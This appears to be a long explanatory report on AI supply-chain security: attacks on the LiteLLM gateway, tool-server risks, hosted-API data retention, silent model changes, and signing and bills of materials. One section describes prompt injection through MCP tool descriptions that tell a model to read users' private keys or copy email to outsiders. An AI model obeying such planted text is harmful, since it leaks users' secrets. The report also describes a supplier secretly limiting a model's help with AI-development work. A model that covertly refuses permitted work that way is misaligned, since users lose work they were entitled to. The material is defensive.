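Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data that AI developers use to improve their models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack.

The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor. The SANS Internet Storm Center lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. Leaked videos would pose a lasting risk to Mercor's experts because they cannot change their faces. The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network, which Mercor could replace in minutes. Fortune cites unconfirmed reports that the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their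 secret AI projects.

On 25 June, Mercor wrote to its experts that the incident had affected their personal information, and offered them credit monitoring. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which fits Trivy better. A developer that bought data from Mercor was three steps away from the original theft at Trivy, so it was unlikely to have Trivy on its vendor list.

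Nobody knows how many other companies were harmed. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and in August linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. A company's presence in the archive doesn't prove that an attacker got into its systems. However, a stolen key works until its owner replaces it, so a release that was available for a few hours can put a company at risk for months.

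### Why a gateway is worth attacking

Unlike most packages, a gateway has to hold secrets of its own, namely the keys for every model supplier it connects to. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* argues that this made the attack so severe. Every prompt also passes through the gateway, so an attacker who controlled the invoice company's gateway could read each customer's payees, amounts and bank accounts. Even with the model working correctly, the attacker could change its answer on the way back, for example by substituting another account number.

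A gateway can leak secrets even without an attack. On 18 March, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a bug that could write customers' API keys to logs in plain text when they used certain custom safety filters.

Model keys are also easy to turn into money. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models and leave the owner with the bill, a practice known as "LLMjacking". *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in the second LiteLLM attack, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could reach.

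### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private release repository, short-lived publishing credentials, signed container images, and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. LiteLLM had also announced an updated SOC 2 report six weeks before the attack.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a leaked key that LiteLLM never revoked. Someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The company quickly noticed and removed the file, but left the key active. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The token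 gave full control over every repository, although the platform's agents only needed to propose code changes.

The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens and to point the release process at a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The attacker then triggered the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Approval normally had to come from the device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to ship fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

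LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so a valid signature gave customers no warning. Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes on 21 October and was downloaded about 49,000 times. LiteLLM's container images (ready-to-run copies of the software), including the one labelled "latest", carried the malware for about two and a half hours. Customers who ran the official image had escaped in March, but anyone who therefore considered it safe and always fetched the latest one was exposed in October.

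### What tool servers may do

The plugin that brought LiteLLM onto the FutureSearch engineer's machine used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server gives the application a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. The application passes the list to the model. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the server runs the tool.

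A tool server's permissions depend on where it runs. On the company's own machine, it has the rights of the account that started it, like any program, so a server that only has to search a mailbox may also be able to read a folder full of keys. A server that the supplier runs elsewhere can't read that folder, but the company gives it an access token for the mailbox, which the supplier stores. Either way, the invoice company's tool server can read every invoice that arrives and send email in the company's name.

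Packages, plugins and tool servers can also have ordinary flaws. In April 2026, OX Security published an advisory on Anthropic's software kit for MCP, whose component for starting local servers runs any command it receives. LiteLLM, which can connect applications to models and tool servers, had to fix the problem in its own product, though only someone with a valid LiteLLM key could have exploited it there.

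### Changes after approval

A company typically reviews a tool server once, when somebody first wants to use it. Many setups then fetch the newest version each time the server starts, and a supplier that hosts the server can change the code at any time without its customers seeing the change.

The invoice company's set-up closely resembles the case of postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the mail service Postmark. An independent developer published it on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages, without Postmark's involvement. Early versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Koi Security exposed this about a week later and reported that the package had around 1,500 downloads a week. The developer then deleted it from npm, but installed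 copies kept forwarding mail until customers removed them.

A server's tool descriptions can also do harm without any malicious code, because the model reads them as part of its input and may follow instructions in them. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's private keys and pass them to the tool as an extra input, while the user saw little more than a request to add the numbers.

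The instructions in a tool's description may concern a tool on another server. Suppose the invoice company connected a currency converter alongside its email server, and the converter's description contained an instruction to copy every purchase-order message to an outside address. The email server would send the copies, even though its own code and description were sound. Reviewing each server separately would not reveal the problem unless the reviewer read the descriptions as carefully as the code. A server can also change its descriptions later. MCP lets the server notify the application that its tools have changed, but the application decides whether anyone must approve them again.

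Estimates of how common such problems are depend heavily on what researchers count. Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of manipulated tool descriptions in 5.5% and ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2%, though a scanner's warning does not prove bad intent. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, applied a stricter test to skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an AI agent loads for particular kinds of task. They examined the behaviour of 98,380 skills from two public collections and confirmed 157 as malicious, or roughly one in 630. Ali and Case found a lower rate, one in 2,600, among models on Hugging Face, but the methods differ too much for a close comparison.

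### Stolen tokens: the Drift case

A connected service can also expose its customers even when they have installed nothing and nobody has changed the product. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, by granting it an OAuth token. Such a token lets one service act in another on the customer's behalf, usually without a password or second login step.

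Attackers broke into Salesloft's GitHub account in the first half of 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export data from Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. The theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations, including security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

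Okta, which makes login software, avoided a breach because it accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved internet addresses. The attackers had a token for the account but were not connecting from an approved address. The invoice company would have equivalent protection if its mail service accepted the tool server's token only from the tool server's own address.

### What each defence would have stopped

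The table applies five defences to the four cases. Separate build credentials are a measure for the supplier, and the customer takes the others.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | postmark-mcp | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Yes | Yes | Yes, if pinned to an earlier version | No |
| Three-day delay | Yes | Yes | No, discovery took longer | No |
| Separate build credentials | Yes | No, the attacker controlled the pipeline | No, the publisher was the attacker | Unclear |
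| Narrow permissions | Smaller loss | Smaller loss | Little, since it needed to send email | Smaller loss, or none |
| Re-approval after changes | Only if it covered packages | Only if it covered packages | Only if the reviewer read the code | No |

Pinning means recording the exact version of a component and installing only that version until someone changes the record. The record should include a hash of the file, because an attacker can move a version label to different code, as the Trivy attackers did. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists a version and hash for every package, including those that other packages bring in. A lock file that covered only the company's application would not have helped the FutureSearch engineer, because the malware arrived through an editor plugin.

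PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs in March were unpinned and fetched the newest version. In October the share was perhaps a fifth, based on the 49,000 downloads and a normal rate of about 23 million a week. The counts come from different companies, so the drop may not be real, but more careful users could explain it.

A pinned version may also have flaws that are discovered later. In March LiteLLM advised customers to stay on 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a later verified release. In April it announced a serious flaw in the code that checks API keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a customer still pinned to 1.82.6 was running a vulnerable gateway.

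A release delay makes the installer ignore any version younger than, say, three days. Aqua Security's commercial edition of Trivy escaped the March attack partly because it deliberately lags behind the open-source edition. If everybody waits, however, no user will discover the malware, as happened in March when a user's machine crashed. Specialists seem able to find malware without waiting for victims, since several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). A delay would not have caught the moved Trivy labels, because the attackers had copied the dates of the original versions.

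The delay also holds back urgent fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where the vulnerability was. LiteLLM argues that AI agents make this worse, and plans to distribute its most serious fixes privately before publishing them. PyPI's answer is to combine the delay with vulnerability scanning, and some update tools let security fixes through by default. This seems the right compromise for the invoice company, as long as someone reads the alerts.

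Separate build credentials would have stopped the March attack at LiteLLM. The compromised scanner would still have run, but in an environment with no publishing keys to steal. In October the attacker could change the release process itself, so separation no longer helped. Revoking the leaked master key in May would have helped, as would giving the agent platform a token that could only propose changes. Trivy's makers made a similar mistake when they replaced only some of their credentials. The invoice company can apply the same separation by keeping customers' data and production keys off the machines that install new packages.

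Narrow permissions limit what malware can take, though they don't keep it out. The invoice company could put a spending cap on its hosted API key and let the gateway's server connect only to the model supplier and the few other addresses it needs. In both attacks the malware sent the stolen data to an address outside that list. The Trivy malware, however, had a fallback that posted the data to the victim's own GitHub account, and a build machine usually has to reach GitHub. For the email server, the company could restrict recipients at the mail service, where a blind copy hidden from the model would still be visible.

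The company could also install less software. In May 2026 attackers poisoned the Python package of Mistral, a French model developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of through the package. An application that uses only two models may not need a gateway that supports more than a hundred.

Re-approval works best for tool descriptions. The application can save the approved text and, if it changes, block the tool until someone reviews it. This would catch new instructions added to a description, but not the change in postmark-mcp, which was in the code. If the server runs on the company's own machine, a reviewer can compare the old and new code and easily spot an added line that copies every email to a stranger. The company can't do this when the supplier runs the server, because it doesn't have the code.

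## Hosted model APIs

The invoice company has no copy of the hosted model, so it cannot check the model's file hash. It has to rely on the supplier to handle the invoices as promised and to keep running the model the company tested.

### One invoice's path to the model and back

Suppose an invoice with an unusual layout arrives. The gateway package builds a request containing the company's instructions, the invoice as text or an image, the fields it wants back, the model's name, and the secret key for the company's account. Encryption protects the request in transit, but the supplier has to decrypt it to run the model, so the supplier can read everything on the invoice. The company could remove some details first, but not the bank account details, because it wants the model to read those.

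The supplier may use automated classifiers to check the request for misuse. The supplier returns the model's answer with details such as the model's name and the amount of text processed.

After an API request, OpenAI can keep abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to look for misuse, and application state, which certain features need to work. The logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or a risk of harm requires longer.

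The application state OpenAI stores depends on which API endpoint the company's programmers use. The Chat Completions endpoint normally stores none. The Responses endpoint stores each response for at least 30 days by default, and the Conversations endpoint stores the exchange until the company deletes it. A programmer who switched from Chat Completions to Conversations would therefore keep customers' invoices at OpenAI indefinitely, without anyone signing a new agreement.

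### What three suppliers promise

The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and, for the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* (2026) and *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission | Not to improve products, if the customer pays |
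| Storage of ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | None by default; 30 days for the most capable models | 55 days |
| People who may read flagged content | Staff and outside moderators | A small group of approved reviewers | Authorised employees |
| Zero data retention | With approval | By arrangement, but not normally for the most capable models | With approval for each project |

The suppliers make similar promises about training, except that Google may use abuse logs to train the models that enforce its policies. Customers can't check these promises directly because they never see what a supplier trains on.

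Retention is harder to determine, and the answer can depend on which of a supplier's pages one reads. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its developer documentation, it stores no conversation content by default. Both can be true, since content deleted immediately is also deleted within 30 days, but the invoice company should record the stricter promise only if its contract contains it.

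Data-handling terms also depend on how a customer gets access to a model. Customers who use Google's ordinary models through Google Cloud come under different rules from Gemini API users. On Google Cloud, Google may log a prompt only if a classifier finds suspicious activity, and may then keep it for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. A company that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock has Amazon as its data processor, while one that buys it from Anthropic has Anthropic, so a vendor list that says only "Claude" doesn't identify the processor.

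### Zero retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the supplier doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the response. A company that has promised confidentiality has an obvious reason to ask for this, but it covers less than the name suggests.

Some features have to store data. Anthropic's batch processing keeps jobs for 29 days, and zero-retention customers can still use it. Google stores prompts for 30 days when a model uses Google Search to support an answer, and customers can't turn off this storage. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and retains any image its classifier flags, whatever the customer's settings. The scan includes invoices sent as images, though a false match on one seems very unlikely. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

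The newest models come with stricter data retention terms. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Reviewers can open one only through a controlled route, typically after a flag, and cannot alter the log of their access.

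A customer with zero retention can keep it for most of its work and turn on storage in one separate workspace. But a programmer who turns on storage only to get the better model may not realise that this is a decision about customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's different approach, a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers have to provide the storage. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice, so neither company offers zero retention unconditionally.

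Google Cloud's terms for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's documentation. Google requires customers to share the stored prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Perhaps Anthropic's tools analyse the data there, since Google mentions that model providers run such tools, but the invoice company would have to ask.

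### The supplier's own suppliers

Model suppliers use other companies, called sub-processors in data-protection contracts, to store and process customer data. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025), effective 30 April 2025, named twelve outside companies, of which only Microsoft provided cloud infrastructure. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) named nineteen, six of which provided cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras.

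OpenAI may send samples of flagged content to TaskUs, which works from the Philippines, or to Accenture, whose staff help with moderation. Zero retention removes a few companies from the chain, including the data warehouse Snowflake.

OpenAI announces changes to its subprocessor list on its blog, in its products or by email to subscribers, and customers have 30 days to object. A company that never subscribed could easily miss the notice. By default, Anthropic may route requests to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia, according to its *Where are your servers located?*.

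### The Mixpanel incident

Reading such a list carefully would not have warned anyone about Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study activity on the website where developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about some of the site's users.

Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* reports that the company detected a smishing (phishing by text message) attack on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned of the break-in on 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day.

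The dataset held names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating-system details, referring websites, and organisation or user IDs, but no prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details. In December OpenAI clarified that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who had submitted support tickets or logged in to the developer site.

This was mild for a data breach. The danger for the invoice company would be an attacker emailing the engineer who manages its account, quoting the correct organisation ID to be convincing, and asking for the API key. The attacker could then use the key to run up bills in the company's name.

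Mixpanel is not on OpenAI's April 2025 list of sub-processors. The list covers only companies that process "Customer Data" as OpenAI's contract defines it, and records of who logs in to a developer account probably fall outside that definition. OpenAI's rules on where it stores data also exclude account information and analytics. A customer could therefore have reviewed every listed sub-processor without knowing that Mixpanel held its engineers' details.

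OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, extended its security reviews of other vendors and tightened its requirements for them. Its customers could not have taken those steps and could only have limited the data available to steal, by giving few people accounts on the developer site, and protected those accounts with multi-factor authentication, as OpenAI advised.

### A model's name and the model behind it

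The company also relies on the model staying the same. Suppliers often offer a model under both a short name, or alias, and a dated name, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. The dated name identifies one version, called a snapshot, but the supplier can point the alias to a newer version, much as the Trivy attackers moved version tags to different code. Suppliers normally switch versions to improve the model, but a model that is better on average may be worse at reading a particular kind of invoice.

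Using the dated name avoids this until the supplier retires that version. The customer will at least notice the retirement, because requests to the retired version fail.

Even when a model's name and weights stay the same, the supplier can change other things that affect its answers: the chips, the software that runs the model on them, the method for picking each next word, and the system that distributes requests among servers.

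### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such changes in Claude. In early August, users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic at first could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and found three unrelated faults.

One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users could get repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

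Another was a configuration mistake on 25 August, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It made Claude sometimes give high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those tokens faster, but a bug in it occasionally dropped the most likely token. This happened only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared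 or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's own tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In an essay or a computer program, it can correct itself a line later, but a single wrong digit in an account number is enough to send the money elsewhere or make the payment fail. The invoice company is therefore more exposed to this kind of fault than the average customer, and the supplier's general benchmarks are less likely to reveal it.

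Anthropic also blamed its privacy controls, which limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. A customer that asks its supplier to store nothing should expect the supplier to diagnose problems more slowly, and should keep its own copies of requests and answers.

Anthropic now runs more sensitive tests, including some on production systems, and checks for unexpected characters before deploying a change. It has stated that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

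### Requests that a different model answers

A supplier may deliberately send a request to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that its less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests that classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic promised to inform users each time. It acknowledged that the classifiers would also flag some harmless requests.

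An application that uses the API does not switch to another model by default when a request is refused. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the customer instead receives a refusal with empty content and status code 200, the standard web code for success. If the invoice company's software checks only the status code, it will treat the refusal as a completed reading and pass on an empty invoice.

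This could happen even though the company never asks about weapons or hacking. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An invoice for virology supplies or for a security test of a client's network might be enough to trigger them.

The company can ask Anthropic to retry refused requests automatically on another model. By default, Anthropic picks that model, and its choices may change. The company can instead name up to three permitted models, which is better if it has tested them. The response includes the name of the model that answered. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour without the marker that normally shows the handover, so the software should check the model name in every response.

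Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with an intervention that customers could not see. According to the technical document published with the model, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He reported on 11 June that, after an outcry, Anthropic had apologised and told the magazine WIRED that it would make the safeguard visible. The intervention is very unlikely to have affected invoices, but it shows that a supplier can deliberately weaken some answers without telling the user. In this case, the warning was inside a 319-page document.

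### Testing whether two models are the same

The easiest check is to record the model name in every response and raise an alert when it differs from the expected one. This catches a declared fallback, and also a moved alias if the supplier reports the full version. It would not have caught Anthropic's three faults, because the model name was correct throughout.

It also doesn't protect against a dishonest reseller. Many companies sell access to models that others developed, and a customer may prefer a reseller because it is cheaper or offers many models under one account. A reseller can save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed copy with less precise weights, while still returning the name of the model the customer requested.

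*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking whether an API serves the expected model as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The customer collects answers from the API and from a reference it trusts, using the same prompts and settings. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy the customer runs itself. For a closed model, it can be the developer's own API, or answers saved on the day the customer approved the model.

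A single pair of answers proves little, because a model usually words its answers differently each time. The test therefore compares whole sets. It needs a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. Call the average similarity between two reference answers S(R,R), between two API answers S(A,A), and between one of each S(R,A). The distance between the two sources is then

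D = S(R,R) + S(A,A) − 2 × S(R,A)

If the same model produced both sets, an API answer resembles a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and D is close to zero. If the three averages are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, D is 0.90 + 0.88 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.18.

To test whether a D of 0.18 could be due to chance, the customer pools the answers to each prompt, randomly relabels them "reference" or "API", and recalculates D, repeating this, say, 1,000 times. If only five of the random labellings give a D of 0.18 or more, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times, and the customer can be fairly sure that the two sources differ.

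Test prompts that allow long and varied answers work best, because almost any competent model will extract the same due date from a clear invoice. The customer should also mix the test prompts with its ordinary requests, since a reseller who recognised them could send only those to the genuine model.

A positive result does not prove fraud, because different chips or rounding can also shift a model's answers slightly, and a large enough sample would detect that shift. The test also doesn't measure which of the two models reads invoices better.

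### A regression test with 200 invoices

For that, the invoice company needs a regression test, which repeats the same task and checks whether the results have got worse. It could assemble 200 invoices with unusual layouts and known answers, and count a result as correct only if the payee, amount, due date and bank account all match.

When it approves the model, it runs the set ten times to get a reliable baseline. If 1,900 of the 2,000 readings are correct, accuracy is 95%, and a later run should contain about ten errors. If nothing has changed and errors are independent, the probability of 15 or more errors is 7.8%, and of 16 or more it is 4.4%. With the usual 5% threshold, the alarm should therefore go off at 16 or more errors, an accuracy of 92% or below. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower than 4.4%, because the same difficult invoices tend to fail every time, so the total varies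 less.

A weekly test would still give up to about two false alarms a year. The company can reduce these by repeating the test straight away and acting only if the second run also has 16 or more errors. Chance alone would cause both runs to have that many errors less than once in 500 attempts.

If there was only one baseline run, it is better to compare results invoice by invoice. Suppose the number correct drops from 190 to 184. If six invoices went from right to wrong and none improved, that would happen by chance one time in 64, assuming changes in either direction are equally likely. If ten got worse and four improved, the net drop is also six, but a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real decline.

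The test detects large drops in accuracy more reliably than small ones. A single run would raise the alarm about 86% of the time if true accuracy fell to 90%, but only just over half the time if it fell to 92%. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests in its early weeks, so it would have affected one or two of the 200 invoices on average, and none in about one run in five. The company would have a better chance of noticing such an error in its daily work, by tracking how often clerks correct a reading, how many answers come back empty, and how many account numbers fail their check digits.

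The 200 invoices should be invented, or real with the names and account numbers replaced, because the company sends them to the supplier every week and each run may leave another copy in the supplier's logs.

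## Inventories, signatures and records of origin

The invoice company holds the files for the open-weight model, the adapter, the dataset and the gateway package, so it can keep better evidence about them than about the hosted model. A hash shows whether a file has changed, a signature shows who signed it, and a provenance record shows how it was built.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

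A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the company hashes the adapter on the day it approves it, it can later confirm that it is still running the same file. The check doesn't detect earlier problems, so an adapter that already had a backdoor on that day will still pass.

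A publisher signs a file by combining the file's hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check is useful only if the company knows whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key and the signature will be valid.

A provenance record lists an artifact's inputs and the process that produced it. For the adapter, it might include the hashes of the base model, the training data and the training script. LiteLLM's October malware had a valid signature, but a provenance record that included the source repository's name might have exposed the lookalike to any customer whose software checked for an exact match.

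*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends signing to claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. A signature ties the score to whoever reported it and makes changes by anyone else detectable, but the score may still be wrong. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign the backdoored model, and its hash, signature and provenance record would all be accurate.

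### What a bill of materials holds

The current baseline for software bills of materials is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. It replaces a 2021 list and creates no legal requirements.

The baseline has 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm, and relationship to the components that depend on it. The other nine describe the document itself, including its author, its date and the tool that made it. The hash and licence fields are new since 2021.

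CISA also expects a bill of materials to include indirect dependencies (the packages that other packages bring in) and to be reissued with every release. The bill should mark any missing information as either unknown to its author or withheld. The two formats in wide use are CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, and SPDX, an international standard.

This covers the gateway package well but the adapter less well. CISA lets a bill leave out files that contain no code, which would include safetensors files. On a literal reading, the invoice company could produce an acceptable bill for its application that omitted both the adapter and its base model. CISA says AI systems may need extra fields and refers readers to separate guidance.

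The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published its minimum elements for AI in May. They extend the ordinary software bill of materials to cover the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls and performance measures. For each model, the bill should give the producer, hash, licence, training methods, known limitations and lineage (the models it was derived from). For each dataset, it should give the source, collection method, licence, hash and whether the data is sensitive.

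The G7 guidance is also voluntary, and the group expects to revise it. The group considered a field for how much an AI system decides on its own but left it out, partly because countries may handle the question differently. That field would matter for the invoice company's email tool.

### An entry for the adapter

The table shows what the invoice company might record about its adapter. Hugging Face identifies each saved state of a repository by a commit hash, which works better as a version than a label that the publisher can move to a different commit.

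| Information | CycloneDX field | SPDX class, field or relationship | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | `type` | `AIPackage` | Machine-learning model |
| Name | `name` | `name` | invoice-reader |
| Supplier | `supplier` | `suppliedBy` | LedgerLab (account name; legal identity unknown) |
| Version | `version` | `packageVersion` | Commit 4e7a91c |
| File hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | SHA-256, beginning 9c41f0 |
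| Licence | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense` | Apache-2.0 |
| Base model | `pedigree` | `descendantOf` | The open-weight model, which has its own entry |
| Training data | `modelCard`, under `datasets` | `trainedOn` | Unknown |
| Evaluation | `modelCard`, under `performanceMetrics` | `metric` | Bank account correct on 1,000 of 1,000 past invoices |

The company wrote this entry because LedgerLab did not supply one, so some rows are more reliable than others. The company calculated the hash and ran the evaluation itself, but it copied the licence from LedgerLab's page and cannot confirm it.

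The bill of materials needs a separate entry for the company's fine-tuned model, with the base model and the adapter listed as ancestors and the public invoice dataset as training data. Otherwise, it would cover the components but omit the model that reads customers' invoices.

### How complete the records are in practice

Most publishers provide too little information to fill in such a table. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's AI-BOM generator, which collects what it can from a model's page and files and scores the result out of 100.

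The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Every bill received 20 points for fields such as the format name and serial number, which are present whatever the publisher has documented, so even these scores are inflated. The fields that matter more for the invoice company were often empty.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 59% |
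| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description beyond a placeholder | 0.2% |

About a third of the models declared both a licence and a dataset, and about one in five had no licence, dataset or research paper.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Hugging Face's standard documentation template has a section on uses and many publishers fill it in. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect the results. A company that generates a bill of materials automatically should read the model's page before accepting an empty field.

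A completed field may also be inaccurate, because the publisher writes the model's page and nothing ensures that the listed datasets are the ones used in training. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a bill of materials with built-in verification, criticises the AI extensions to CycloneDX and SPDX because their trust guarantees are "limited and often unverifiable".

One remedy is to create the record during training instead of afterwards. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits the model, dataset and settings to a platform, which runs the training and produces a signed CycloneDX bill of materials and a separate signed record of the process. Anyone who later receives the dataset or the model can check its hash against that record. The prototype signs everything with one key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any model.

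This approach can't recover the history of LedgerLab's adapter, because LedgerLab trained it elsewhere. The invoice company could use a similar approach for its own fine-tuning, which would at least prove which dataset went into each version.

### Signing a model, from hashing to loading

Signing a model differs from signing an ordinary program because a model consists of several files, some of them many gigabytes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) standard for signing models. The project also has a free tool for this.

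1. The publisher runs the tool on the model's folder, and the tool hashes each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. The tool writes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. This can be done with a private key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity. Sigstore also enters the signing in a public log.
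4. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking it in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The customer downloads the model and the signature file, and tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool confirms that the signature belongs to that identity and that nobody has altered the manifest.
6. The tool hashes the customer's copy of the files and compares the results with the manifest. The customer loads the model only if they match.

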